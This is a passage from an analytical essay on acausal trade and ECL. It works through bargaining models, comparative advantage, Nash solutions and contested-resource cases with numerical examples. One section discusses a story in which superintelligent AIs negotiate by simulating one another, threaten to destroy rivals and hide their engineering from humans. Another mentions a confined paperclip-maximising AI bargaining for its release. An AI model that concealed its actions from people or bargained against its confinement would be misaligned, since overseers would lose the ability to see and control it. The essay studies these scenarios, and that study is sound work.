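Another participant compares acausal trade to carrying out a will, since both involve using resources as an absent person would have wanted. The comparison captures the lack of contact, and an executor, like A, controls goods that someone else has views about. But a will usually benefits people the dead person chose, whereas A expects something in return from the party whose wishes it follows.

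A decides by comparing what it gives up with what it can expect from B, whatever we call the arrangement. The word "trade" can suggest delivery, or a partner with a right to something in return, and a deal between fully separate parties has neither. But avoiding the word can make it seem that A has no reason to give, and whether it has one is a separate question for decision theory.

### One policy in two places

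Another view is that acausal trade is really a way of extending coordination to more places and possibilities, rather than a form of trade. Most people already coordinate with themselves over time. Someone who decides on Monday to save for a holiday relies on herself to follow the same plan on Friday, and we wouldn't normally call this a trade between her Monday and Friday selves. According to one proponent, parties in different places can similarly act on a shared policy, each carrying out its own part.

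This fits exact copies well, since a deal between them is much like one agent deciding in advance what to do in each situation it might face. Parties with different designs and aims need another source for their shared policy. The proponent suggests a shared computation, such as the contract that could settle the terms of a deal. Laws and social norms already play this role where people can communicate. A contract can be far simpler than the parties that follow it, and its result doesn't depend on who runs it or why, just as 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the sum.

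On this view it makes little sense to ask whether the parties trade resources or behaviour. If the shared policy has A spend its units on B's aims and B spend its units on A's, it allocates resources by directing behaviour. A company with two branches does the same when it decides how each branch will use its budget, and neither branch sells anything to the other.

A sceptic in the same discussion asks how anyone could know that a vast and complicated agent will follow the contract, instead of laughing at those who waste resources on it. The proponent answers that a party only has to follow the contract, and that the contract has to determine which kinds of agent would also follow it. This makes the task more manageable, because the contract can consider whole classes of agents instead of modelling one in detail. But it leaves much of the sceptic's question unanswered, because a party still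 has to decide whether to let the contract influence it, and doing so would be foolish without some reason to think that others will too.

That decision also brings back the question of terms. A contract might have aims that differ from those of its signatories. It could require A to give 100 units and B to give none, because this serves its aims best. A would then want to know what it gains by signing, just as a trader would before a sale. Coordination describes well how parties act once they share a policy, but their interests still conflict over which policy to share.

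### Norms instead of trades

Critch argues that norms matter more than trades. He describes an acausal society in which each civilisation has some influence over what the whole society values or tolerates. Its members could discourage certain behaviour by refusing some kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes. He thinks moral philosophy is the human activity that comes closest to working out what such a society would agree on.

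A norm might achieve something that separate deals cannot. Suppose each of eleven parties can refrain from something the others dislike. A party that refrains loses 10, and each of the other ten gains 2. If only two parties agree to refrain, each loses 10 and gains 2, but if all eleven do, each loses 10 and gains 20. An evidential agent has reason to join in if its own restraint raises the probability that each other party refrains by more than 50 percentage points.

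Parties who can't confer also need to arrive at the same norm. Critch thinks norms about respecting boundaries are good candidates. He uses "boundary" to mean something that roughly separates one region from another, such as a cell membrane, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only in ways that those on the other side consent to. In a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, he explains that a boundary exists whatever anyone thinks of it, so someone considering a norm about it can easily imagine many others considering the same norm.

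Critch takes a related approach in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He imagines games in which very different intelligent beings all try to give the same answer to a moral question. They know the question and have some general knowledge of the pressures that shape successful civilisations. One can claim that they would converge on a particular answer without claiming that the answer is morally right.

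The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* finds the emphasis on boundaries somewhat plausible but says that Critch has produced few convincing mathematical models to support it. Human moral philosophy may also reflect peculiarities of humans and of life on Earth. And it is unclear who belongs to the society in question. Other civilisations might not consider humans advanced enough to count, or might already regard them as defectors because of how they treat animals. This last doubt seems especially serious, because a party has little reason to follow a norm if those it hopes to influence do not count it as a member.

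Even if Critch is right, his view doesn't support a contrast between behaviour and resources. One of the norms he suggests is that a company should not have unrestricted access to another company's bank accounts. This rule governs behaviour, but its purpose is to settle who controls the money. A norm that each civilisation may decide how to use the resources in its own region would do the same on a larger scale.

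That norm would not make A and B any better off, however. Neither can enter the other's region, so both would comply automatically, and if they agreed on nothing else, each would keep its units and end with 100. Critch's norms matter more when someone could break them. Civilisations that will eventually meet could invade each other. Even fully separate civilisations might, in a sense, intrude on each other if someone in one region built copies of the other civilisation's members on that civilisation's behalf. Critch proposes that separate civilisations should obtain consent before filling each other's regions with such copies.

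## How each party's own resources enter a deal

Even if the parties trade only behaviour, each party's resources in its own region determine how much it can do for the other and what it gives up by doing so.

A simple model of acausal trade has rooms with one possible agent in each. The agents never meet, and each acts only in its own room. Each has some probability of existing and its own utility to maximise, but it can give up some of that utility to raise another agent's. It may be unsure what the others want or how many rooms there are. The model excludes cases with infinitely many rooms, because it is unclear how to rank outcomes in an infinite world. It also excludes bargains that agents would have struck before they knew their own aims, so an agent that wants staples owes nothing to those who want paperclips merely because it might have been built to want them. If such bargains were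 allowed, all the agents might end up maximising a single joint utility function, whatever each of them originally wanted.

Each party's resources affect such a deal through an exchange rate, which is how much utility the party can add for another agent per unit of its own utility that it gives up. The examples so far have used a rate of three to one for A and B without explaining why. The rate could come from differences between their regions or from the way each party's aims respond to extra resources.

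### Comparative advantage

LessWrong's example of differing regions has only two resources, time and space. Agent T gets most of its utility from time, and agent S from space. Either might run in a region rich in time or in one rich in space. The question is which program would best serve T's aims on average, given that nobody knows in advance where it will run.

Suppose each agent has an even chance of running in either kind of region, independently of the other. In a region that suits its aims, an agent can produce 100 units of utility for itself. In the other kind, it can produce 10 for itself or 100 for the other agent. If each agent serves only its own aims, T averages 55. If both serve whichever aims suit the region they are in, T averages 100, with 50 coming from its own region and 50 from S's. Even if T already knows that it is in a region rich in space, it gives up only 10 and can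 expect 50 from S, provided that S's policy depends on T's in the way a deal requires.

Economists would call this comparative advantage. A region has a comparative advantage in a good if making it there means giving up less of other goods than making it elsewhere would. A region can have this advantage even if it is worse at making everything. Suppose A wants widgets, B wants diamonds, and their regions can produce the following amounts.

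| | All resources on widgets | All resources on diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| **A's region** | 100 | 200 |
| **B's region** | 600 | 300 |

B's region can produce more of either good than A's. If each party serves only itself, A makes 100 widgets and B makes 300 diamonds. But making a widget means giving up two diamonds in A's region and only half a diamond in B's. If A makes only diamonds and B divides its resources equally between the two goods, there are 300 widgets and 350 diamonds, so both parties do better. If B made only widgets, there would be 600 widgets but only 200 diamonds, and B would do better with no deal.

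One proponent of trade between universes concluded in April 2026 that most of our universe would eventually go to making whatever it is comparatively best at making, even if nobody here wants it. Regions might differ in their physical laws, how much empty space or dense energy they contain, or whether they have neighbours. A civilisation in a crowded region might be well placed to promote peace, for example. A civilisation near the end of its universe's useful life has different opportunities from one that has just begun.

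A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* draws a similar conclusion about individuals. He thinks his own values should have little influence on what he does, because they are one sample among countless others. He thinks his actions should instead depend on the distribution of values and resources around the universe, including his own comparative advantage.

This requires a lot of knowledge, because a party can't identify its comparative advantage without some idea of what other regions are like. There is also reason to expect the advantages to be small, because surroundings shape what agents want. If agents like T mostly arise where time is plentiful, and agents like S where space is, most of them already live in regions that suit them. Suppose each is 90% likely to be in the region that suits it. T then averages 91 on its own and 100 with the deal, so the deal adds 9 instead of 45.

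The example is also unusually simple. LessWrong acknowledges that agents with complex aims may need a complex mix of resources, and an agent might then be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading.

### Diminishing returns

Two parties can also gain from a deal when their regions are identical. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of resources, and each party's utility is the square root of the units spent on its aims in A's region plus the square root of the units spent on its aims in B's region. If each spends all its units on its own aims, each gets √100 = 10. If each spends 50 units on its own aims and 50 on the other's, each gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1.

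The gain arises because the early units spent on an aim in any one region do more than later ones. When A moves its first unit from its own aims to B's, A loses about 0.05 and B gains 1. As A gives more, it loses more for each unit of B's gain, and by the fiftieth unit A would lose as much from a further gift as B would gain. Treutlein points out more generally that a party which has so far served only its own aims can often begin to help others with almost no loss to those aims. He credits the idea to Robin Hanson, who called it "marginal charity".

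Aims such as preserving species or relieving suffering plausibly work like this, since the easiest opportunities in a region run out. A party that wants as many of some object as possible may get the same return from its last unit as from its first, in which case this source of gain disappears. For there to be a gain, returns must also diminish separately in each region. If A's utility were the square root of all the units spent on its aims anywhere, 100 units would give it a utility of 10 however the parties divided them between regions.

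One act can serve two aims. If A wants staples and B wants green things, either of them can make green staples. Suppose each unit of resources spent on green staples gives both parties 0.75 units of utility, while a unit spent on one party's aims alone gives that party 1. If each party spends 100 units on green staples, each gets 150 units of utility instead of 100. If A wanted blue things instead of staples, they could not combine their aims like this.

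### Caring about places one never sees

All these gains require each party to care about what happens in the other's region. In the square-root example, if A cares only about its own region, giving away 50 units reduces its utility from 10 to about 7.1, and nothing B does can make up for the loss. The objection that goods are useless to a party that cannot receive them is therefore correct for parties that care only about their own region.

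That excludes anyone whose aims are to survive, to be comfortable or to own things. A collector could gain from an acausal deal if she wants certain paintings to exist, but not if she wants to hang them on her wall. It also excludes aims that need a connection between regions. If A wants as many people as possible to belong to a single network in which everyone knows everyone else's name, B can build a second network but can't add anyone to A's.

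Party A only has to want its own aims met in B's region as well as in its own. It doesn't have to care about B or share any of B's aims.

A party might also care about distant places, but less than about its own. Let *w* be the weight A puts on a unit of utility in B's region, relative to one at home. In the running example, B's gift is worth 300*w* to A, so giving is worthwhile when *w*(*p* − *q*) is more than one third. The weight has the same effect as doubt about whether B exists. Even if B is certain to choose as A does, giving is worthwhile only if A cares more than a third as much about B's region as about its own.

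It is uncertain whether many agents have such aims. In the comments on Aram Ebtekar's *Help me understand: how do multiverse acausal trades work?* (2025), one participant suspects that agents following the decision theory evolution favours won't trade across a multiverse. Another replies that people could send a spaceship past an event horizon, from which no signal can return, and still care what happened on board. Those events could no longer affect anybody's genetic fitness back home, so he sees no strong reason for agents to develop concern for only one universe. The example shows that evolution can produce concern for unreachable places. But that concern probably began as concern for people nearby, and we can infer little from it about how common such aims are elsewhere.

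### Treutlein's model

Treutlein's model of ECL brings resources, aims and uncertainty together. Each player is a separate universe with a civilisation in it. Each player has a type, which covers both what the civilisation values and what its circumstances allow it to do. A player knows its own type and has beliefs about how likely each type is elsewhere. The expected utility of a player of type *t* is

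*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) × *u*(*t′*, *t*).

Here *n* is the number of players, and *u*(*t′*, *t*) is the utility that a player of type *t′* produces for one of type *t*. *p*(*t′* | *t*) is the probability a player of type *t* assigns to any given other player being of type *t′*. The sum runs over all types, including *t*. The first term is the utility the player produces for itself, and the rest is the utility it expects from all the other players.

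Suppose there are 1,001 players under the same terms as in the running example, and A thinks each of the others is equally likely to be of its own type or of B's. If all the players keep their units, A gets 100 from its own region and expects 50,000 from the rest. If they all give their units to the other type, A gets nothing from its own region and expects 150,000 from the rest. A's own 100 units hardly affect its total.

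The formula multiplies a type's probability by what that type can produce. A type that can do only half as much for A therefore contributes the same as a type that can do the full amount but is half as probable. Treutlein also gives less weight to types that are less likely to cooperate.

The formula adds up each region's contribution, so it assumes that a party's total utility is a sum of terms that each depend on what happens in only one region. This property is called additive separability, and both the running example and the square-root example have it. Treutlein concedes that the assumption rules out some notable values, such as a concern for the average happiness of all beings everywhere.

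Treutlein also assumes that there are finitely many players and that they all assign the same probabilities to the different types before learning their own. The first assumption is awkward because a universe large enough for ECL would most likely be infinite. He is unsure how far ECL would break down without the shared probabilities.

Treutlein adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium to find out which arrangements rational players could settle on. In a dependency equilibrium, each player's act does best given what that act indicates about the others' acts. Treutlein proves that an arrangement is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as when each serves only its own aims. Dependency equilibria therefore include lopsided deals, as program equilibria do, and the parties still need a way to choose terms.

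### One weighted sum

Any reasonable compromise should be Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Treutlein proves that if utilities are additively separable, the parties reach such an outcome when they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with a positive weight for each. If their options vary smoothly and they maximise different sums, the outcome is never Pareto optimal.

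To see why, suppose A can produce 2 units of utility for B by giving up 1 of its own, while B can produce 1 unit for A by giving up 1. If A gives up 1 unit and B gives up 1.5, A gains 1.5 and B gains 2, so each ends up 0.5 better off. Such a swap exists whenever their exchange rates differ, so the rates must be equal at a Pareto-optimal outcome. Parties who maximise the same weighted sum arrive at equal rates without consulting each other.

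In the square-root example, if both parties weight the two utilities equally, they divide their units equally and get about 14.1 each. If each gives its own utility double weight, each spends 80 units on itself and 20 on the other, and both get about 13.4, which is still better than 10. In the running example, where every unit is worth the same, some self-favouring does no harm. A and B will both still give everything as long as each weights its own utility less than three times as heavily as the other's.

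However, both parties gain only if neither of the shared weights is more than about 1.7 times the other. If A and B both gave A's utility double weight, A would get about 17.9 and B about 8.9, which is less than B gets with no deal.

The choice of weights is harder still because utilities have no natural common unit. Oesterheld suggests rescaling each party's utility so that all have the same variance (spread across the possible outcomes). Treutlein supports this method by citing MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who showed that, under strong assumptions of ignorance about what people want, it gives everyone the same chance of changing the group's choice.

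Treutlein warns that general rules like this one can leave somebody worse off. In his counterexample, two parties each get zero without a deal. The first can give up 1 to benefit the second by 3, but the second can do nothing to help the first. Their utilities already have equal variance, so the method requires the first party to make the sacrifice for nothing in return. An updateless agent might accept a loss in its actual situation for gains in other situations it could have been in. Treutlein replies that even such an agent starts with some beliefs, and will join only if those beliefs lead it to expect a gain from the compromise. That seems right if the compromise is a trade, though someone who regards it as a theory of fairness might accept the loss.

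Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older abbreviation for ECL) agrees that all cooperators would ideally maximise the same compromise function. But it considers a detailed, probabilistic version too noisy and laborious to consult for every decision, so it recommends rules of thumb. One is to help other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming those values for a comparatively small gain.

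Such a rule can work well when returns diminish. If A and B in the square-root example each give only their first 10 units, both get about 12.6. This captures nearly two thirds of the full gain without either having to calculate the ideal division.

### The case for the Nash solution

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly, using the Nash bargaining solution (the largest product of the parties' gains), and then derive the weights from that outcome. One argument for this solution is that only it satisfies four principles that strangers might accept independently. The terms should waste no possible gains, and they should not change if a party's utility is measured on a different scale or if the parties are listed in a different order. If some parties' payoffs stay fixed and the rest renegotiate, they should reach the same terms again.

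In a standard model of haggling, two parties take turns making offers, with a small risk at each step that talks collapse. As that risk approaches zero, the terms also approach the Nash solution. Nobody haggles in ECL, so this counts only as evidence that different lines of reasoning lead to the same solution.

Treutlein compares the Nash solution with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could hope for. He imagines three parties, two of which want exactly the same thing, dividing one extra unit of utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that pair half of the unit, while the Nash solution gives them two thirds. He thinks two thirds is correct, because two parties with different aims would each have got a third. His argument depends on counting parties instead of aims, and distant parties might not count in the same way.

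He also found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution when he searched Google Scholar. He admits that this may be because Nash is famous and his solution came first, but he thinks other civilisations would probably also discover such a simple formula early. The number of papers by economists on Earth is weak evidence about what economists elsewhere would study, though a simple rule is more likely to occur to everyone than a complicated one.

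Treutlein's example of Alice and Bob illustrates the solution for parties with unequal resources. Alice has 10 units and Bob has 5. Alice gets 1 unit of utility for every unit spent on her aims, in either region. Bob's returns diminish separately in each region, so *x* units spent on his aims in one region give him √(2*x*) units of utility.

| | No deal | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice spends on herself / on Bob** | 10 / 0 | 8.15 / 1.85 |
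| **Bob spends on himself / on Alice** | 5 / 0 | 1.85 / 3.15 |
| **Alice's utility** | 10 | 11.3 |
| **Bob's utility** | 3.16 | 3.84 |

Bob spends more than half of his smaller stock on Alice. Only 3.7 units now serve his aims, compared with 5 before, but he is better off because they are split between two regions and the first units spent in each region help him most. The amounts spent on Bob in the two regions have to be equal. If they weren't, moving some of the spending on Bob from the region with more to the region with less, and moving the same amount of spending on Alice the other way, would help him without making her worse off.

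One weakness of the Nash solution is that it can reward parties who contribute nothing. In another of Treutlein's examples, three parties can each produce 3 units of utility for themselves. Each of the first two could instead produce 2.5 for itself and 2.5 for the other, or 2 for each of the three parties. The third can produce only 0.5 for each of the others. If the first two cooperate and ignore the third, they get 5 each. Under the Nash solution they get about 4.33 each, while the third party keeps serving itself and gets 5.67. The party with the least to offer gains the most, so the other two have a reason to exclude it.

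Treutlein proves that when utilities are additively separable, there is always some arrangement under which no group could make all its members better off by leaving. In this example, one such arrangement gives the first two parties 5 each and the third 3. He suggests making such arrangements possible by changing the baseline from which the parties measure their gains. A party's baseline would be what it could secure if the others made the efficient deals among themselves that were worst for it. Its share would then depend more on whether the others need what it has.

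### The double decrease

Doubt about whether a partner exists can reduce an acausal deal in two ways, which Armstrong called the "double decrease". This happens when each further gift is a greater sacrifice for the giver than the last.

Suppose that once A has raised B's utility by *x*, each further small increase lowers A's own utility by *x* times as much as it raises B's. The same holds when B helps A. If both are certain that the other exists, each should raise the other's utility by 1, because beyond that point the giver loses more than the recipient gains. Giving this much lowers the giver's utility by ½, the area under the line *y* = *x* from 0 to 1. Each party therefore has a net gain of ½.

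Now suppose each thinks there is only a probability *e* that the other exists, and that their choices still match perfectly if it does. When A increases its gift slightly, it can expect only *e* times as much in return, so it should stop when the gift reaches *e*. Giving that much lowers A's own payoff by *e*²/2. B does the same if it exists, so A receives a gift of size *e* with probability *e*, which is worth *e*² on average. A's expected net gain is therefore *e*²/2.

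| Chance that the partner exists | Size of each gift | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.005 |

At 50%, A is half as likely to receive anything, and any gift is half as large because B doubts A too, so the gain falls to a quarter. If the parties instead kept their gifts at full size, each would give up ½ for a 50% chance of receiving 1, and on average neither would gain anything.

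In the running example, every unit is worth the same, so doubt about B's existence either leaves the deal at full size or ends it, rather than gradually reducing it.

Treutlein finds a similar effect when the uncertainty is about how common the other type is. He considers two types with equal resources, each of which thinks other players are at least as likely to share its type as not. His formulas give the following gains under the Nash solution, as a percentage of what each type would get by serving only itself. The logarithmic column is for a stock of a billion units.

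| Chance that another player is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, halving the chance from 50% to 25% removes most of the gain, and each type then spends only 10% of its resources on the other's aims. With logarithmic returns, each type still spends 25%. Every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility, so a quarter of a billion units produces about 93% as much utility as the whole billion. Eric Drexler calls a world like this, where getting a deal at all matters far more than getting a larger share, a "Paretotopia".

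The double decrease can occur even if A is sure that B exists. If A is so unusual that B thinks an agent like A is unlikely to exist, B will offer little. Doubts about a partner's aims, or about whether it will accept the same terms, can also reduce what both sides give.

Having many possible partners can make up for only some of the loss. Suppose A has a hundred possible partners, each 10% likely to exist and each wanting something different, with the same costs as before. On average, ten of them exist. Ten partners certain to exist would bring A a gain of 5, but these hundred bring only 0.5, the same as one certain partner.

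## Shared and contended resources, case by case

In most of the examples so far, each party has had its own stock, but sometimes two parties want the same one. A resource is shared if both parties can physically draw on it, and contended if they have competing claims over its use, whether or not both can reach it. The argument that only behaviour can be traded rules out fully separate parties sharing a resource, but does not rule out their contending for one.

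| Case | Who can reach the resource? | What is contended? | Sense in which a deal is acausal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty players and one prize | All twenty, through the sponsor | A billion dollars | Weak |
| Two AIs that will meet later | Both, in time | Stars, and planets that may produce new rivals | Weak at most |
| Factions that divide space before separating | All of them before launch, then each only its own share | Space before launch, then how to use each share | Neither before launch, strong after separation |
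| Two distant parties who want a third's help | Only the third party | The third party's 100 units | Strong |
| Two distant parties who want one archive to exist | Each only its own materials | Who bears the cost of building | Strong |
| Two possible winners of a coin toss | The winner in each branch | 100 units | Strong between the two winners |

### Twenty players and one prize

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma comes from the same column as his letter to twenty friends. An imaginary oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who each have 48 hours to send a telegram with their name on it. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets a billion dollars. If none or several arrive, nobody gets anything. The trillionaire will withdraw the offer if any player tries to identify or contact another, and the winner must promise in writing never to share the money with the other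 players.

If all twenty reason alike and reach a definite answer, either everyone asks or nobody does, and the sponsor keeps the money either way. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to ask with some probability *p*. The chance that exactly one player asks is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹, which reaches its maximum of (19/20)¹⁹, or about 37.7%, when *p* is 1/20. Each player then has a 1.9% chance of winning, worth about $18.9 million on average. As the number of players *N* grows, with each asking with probability 1/*N*, the chance that somebody wins falls towards 1/*e*, or about 36.8%.

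If the players could talk, they would draw lots to choose one person to send a telegram, and each would win $50 million on average. Isolation therefore costs them more than 60% of that amount. A public random signal, such as the last digit of a share index, would not help by itself, because everyone would see the same digit and the players don't know of any difference between them that they could use to choose the sender.

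Many people object that a player who loses the die roll might as well send her name anyway, since she can't win by holding back. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. For players who doubt their willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result, though he thinks a superrational player wouldn't need it.

The objection is stronger than this answer suggests. If the other nineteen stick to the plan, a player who asks after a bad roll has a 37.7% chance of winning the whole billion. She wins nothing by holding back, whatever the others do. Even if she is certain that the others will reason as she does, asking just wins her nothing either, so an ordinary evidential agent has no positive reason to hold back once she has seen her die. The plan is attractive only to someone choosing a policy before the roll, so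 it needs players who are updateless or can bind themselves in advance.

The plan is also fragile. A single player who always asks would win 37.7% of the time and leave the others with no chance. If two players did this, nobody would ever win.

LessWrong uses this game to introduce the idea behind acausal trade, but the players are not fully separate, because any telegram can stop another player from winning the prize even though it doesn't affect what that player decides. A deal between them is acausal only in the weak sense. Each player offers the others restraint, which is a form of behaviour, but it is valuable only because it leaves a shared resource for somebody else.

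Hofstadter ended the column with a real contest, the Luring Lottery, for a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the number of entries. Readers could enter as many times as they liked by writing the number of entries on a postcard. If everyone else together sends *M* entries, a reader maximises her average winnings by also sending *M*, so readers who follow this reasoning keep outbidding one another. The magazine recommended rolling a die with as many sides as there were likely entrants, and entering once if it came up 1.

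Many readers instead sent enormous numbers. Several wrote a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, and others filled their cards with expressions for the largest number they could fit. The prize shrank to a minute fraction of a cent, and the magazine couldn't work out who had won it. These readers had recently had the chance to read Hofstadter's case for superrationality. But entering took only a postcard, and writing a huge number was part of the fun, so the contest is weak evidence of how people would treat a resource they depended on.

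### Rivals that will meet later

In 2017 Armstrong wrote that he knew of only one major detailed illustration of acausal trade, and that it was fiction. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), an artificial superintelligence wakes up near the centre of a galaxy. It calculates that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe, and that any older one will have an unbeatable lead in resources. Given a few thousand years, it could build weapons that would force some concessions from a stronger rival. It simulates the oldest superintelligence instead of waiting for a war, and tries to negotiate its own surrender with the simulation.

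The simulated elder replies that it, too, would have woken up expecting to surrender. Only one superintelligence can be the oldest, but none has good reason to think it is. The elder describes two stars a thousand light years apart, with civilisations at about the same stage. An AI that wakes up at one star can't tell whether the other has already produced a rival, because the news would take a thousand years to arrive. Both AIs therefore gain from a rule that the stronger will protect the weaker's aims as long as this isn't too inconvenient. They might average their aims, or the stronger might leave the weaker alone in its own star system.

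The elder then demands a second thing, that every AI spare the planets where further AIs might arise and hide its own engineering from the inhabitants. The elder commits itself to destroying any AI that has not promised this. The younger AI accepts, which in the story is why humans see no sign of aliens.

One reader of the story objected that an AI which already exists can do nothing to prevent its own creation, so it should make peace with the rivals it meets and conquer any planet that might produce another. The elder answers by citing Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once he is safe. The traveller therefore does best to be someone who pays even when he no longer needs to. Similarly, the elder acts as though its policy could determine whether it ever came to exist. The reader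 also pointed out that carrying out the threat could be ruinous, because an AI that had conquered many young civilisations might be the stronger side. This seems a serious weakness in the second demand, under which an AI must risk its own destruction to punish something that has already failed to harm it.

Armstrong concluded that the negotiation is not acausal. He called it an acausal-like way of estimating how other AIs will react in later causal interactions. He is right about what enforces the main deal, since each AI fears a war that the other could physically start. The stars in the story are a shared resource that both sides can eventually reach. But the younger AI adopts its policy before any signal has passed between them, based only on a prediction, so this part of their dealings can be called acausal in the weak sense.

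Another reader showed that the terms would depend heavily on physical facts. If attacking is easy, so that either side could ruin 99% of the other's star systems, the two might divide everything equally even though one is much stronger. If defending is easy, the weaker side can threaten only to wreck its own systems, and the stronger side can probably extort some of those systems from it. If nobody can destroy resources quickly, the best the weaker side can do is enjoy what it has until the stronger side arrives.

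A third reader noted that the deal also depends on how each AI values additional resources. An AI that values every paperclip equally would rather fight a war with a 50.001% chance of winning a universe full of paperclips than agree to split the universe evenly. If its utility were instead the square root of the share it controlled, it would prefer the even split to an even chance of winning everything, because a certain half would be worth about 0.71 of the whole and the gamble would be worth 0.5.

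### Dividing space before separating

Parties can also begin with a shared resource and become separate later. One participant in an online discussion imagined several factions on Earth that are about to send out space probes but can't agree on what the probes should do. The factions divide space into shares rather than fight or compromise, and each faction's probes serve only that faction's values.

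When the probes arrive, they turn stars into computers, at first to work out how best to pursue those values and later to simulate one another. Two probes may each conclude that they would have done better in the other's region. They can't change places, but each can do in its own region what the other would have done there. Each does so if it judges from its simulations that the other is likely enough to do the same in return.

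The division before launch is ordinary causal cooperation. All the factions can reach the space they are dividing, and they can talk, inspect one another's probes and retaliate against a faction that aims at somebody else's share. After launch, there may be a long period when the probes are too far apart to bargain usefully but could still reach each other's territory. A deal made then would be acausal only in the weak sense. Once the expansion of space has cut the regions off from each other, nobody can invade, and any further deal is acausal in the strong sense.

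Probes in this position have a large advantage over most acausal traders, because they know that their partners exist and what their partners want. If the factions exchanged source code before launch, each probe could check how the other would reason. The probes may also have seen light from the early history of each other's regions.

However, the same shared history makes it unclear how much of the later deal is acausal. The factions could have written the exchange into their treaty, with a clause requiring any probe to serve another faction's aims if its region turned out to suit those aims better. A causal decision theorist could sign this treaty, because how she designs her probe affects what it will do. If the probe can't reconsider, it is merely carrying out a causal agreement. A probe needs an acausal reason to cooperate only if it is free to break the clause or finds an opportunity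 the treaty didn't cover.

The participant admitted that his story was overly specific and somewhat convoluted. He offered it to show that refusing to consider acausal trade would be foolish in some conceivable circumstances. He also thought it plausible that the limits of simulation would rule out trade across a multiverse.

### Competing for a third party's help

Two parties can also have competing claims on something that neither can reach. The literature seems to contain no worked example, so this one is invented. A, B and C live in three fully separate regions. C has 100 units, which it divides between A's aims and B's aims in proportion to how much it predicts each will help with C's aims.

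If A would give 60 units of help and B would give 30, C spends 66.7 units on A's aims and 33.3 on B's. If A would give 90, C spends 75 on A's aims and 25 on B's. B's aims lose 8.3 units because A is more generous, even though A can't affect C's stock or anybody who can.

The behaviour-only argument assumes that one party can leave less of a stock for another only by using some of it, which is a causal effect. Here A uses none, but B's share still shrinks because C's forecast of A is different. Fully separate parties cannot share a resource, but this example shows that they can contend for one, and that a strongly acausal deal can settle who benefits from it.

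How much help would A and B end up giving? Suppose each unit of help costs the giver 1, and each of C's units is worth 1 to whoever's aims it serves. If A gives *x* and takes B's help to be fixed at *y*, A's net gain is

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

When each gives 25 units, neither can do better by changing only its own amount. Each then has 50 units spent on its aims, for a net gain of 25. With ten rivals instead of two, each gives 9 units and receives 10, so it gains only 1. Together, the ten rivals give 90 units in return for C's 100.

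The proponent of trade between universes who wrote about comparative advantage also argues, in a footnote, that competition would limit what a trader can gain. Suppose Alice, in another universe, would give a lot for a particular QR code to exist somewhere in ours. Someone here might hope to make it and keep most of the gain, but other acausal traders here could make it too, and competition would drive the price down to the cost of making it. If the code is worth 50 to Alice and costs 2 to make, its maker gets about 2. The proponent adds that the comparison with a market isn't quite right, because all the traders might instead adopt a single compromise utility function and pursue that.

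Nate Soares (2022) describes the same kind of competition in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He considers someone who has confined an AI that wants only paperclips, and who offers to release it in return for half the universe. One of his many objections is that a rival team may be about to finish a similar AI, which could offer the first one better terms, so the person would lose the deal. Her bargaining power, like A's, depends on who else could supply what she is selling.

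However, competition may collapse if the rivals think alike. Suppose A and B are certain to give the same amount. A then can't gain a larger share by giving more, because B will give more too. Both do best by giving a token amount, such as 1 unit, which leaves each with a net gain of 49. Their similarity works like a price-fixing agreement, even though they never communicate. C could respond by spending nothing on anyone who would give less than 20. A and B would then each give 20 and gain 30, which is still more than the 25 they get when they compete.

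### One archive for two regions

Parties with separate stocks can still come into conflict because of what they value. In another invented example, A and B are fully separate, and each wants a certain archive to exist, but neither cares where it is or whether there is more than one copy. Each gains 15 units of utility if the archive exists. Either can build it from its own materials, which lowers the builder's utility by 10. The table gives their utilities, with A's first.

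| | B builds | B doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 5, 5 | 5, 15 |
| **A doesn't build** | 15, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the parties are certain to make the same definite choice, both should build, and each gets 5. They waste one archive, so they can do better by randomising, as in the Platonia dilemma. If each builds with probability *p*, independently of the other, each gets on average

15[1 − (1 − *p*)²] − 10*p* = 20*p* − 15*p*².

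This is highest when *p* is 2/3, and each then gets about 6.7. There is a 1 in 9 chance that nobody builds the archive and a 4 in 9 chance that both do.

Two causal decision theorists who randomised would build less often. If each builds with probability 1/3, building and not building are both worth 5 to the other, so neither has a reason to change. There is then a 4 in 9 chance that the archive is never built. It would also be stable for one party always to build and the other never to, but they have no way to agree on who builds.

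Exactly one archive would give the parties an average of 10 each. To build only one, they need something that distinguishes them. Suppose both can see the spinning remnant of a star that exploded midway between them. Because they view it from opposite sides, one sees it turn clockwise and the other anticlockwise. They could follow the rule that whoever sees it turn clockwise builds. The rule would even satisfy a causal decision theorist, since a party that expects the other not to build does better to build. But both parties would have to think of the same rule without consulting each other.

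Each party uses only its own materials here, but A's archive adds 15 to A's utility if B hasn't built one and nothing if B has. The parties' utilities are therefore not additively separable. In Treutlein's separable case, it was enough for the parties to maximise the same weighted sum. Here it isn't, because both could agree that one archive is best and still not know which of them should build it.

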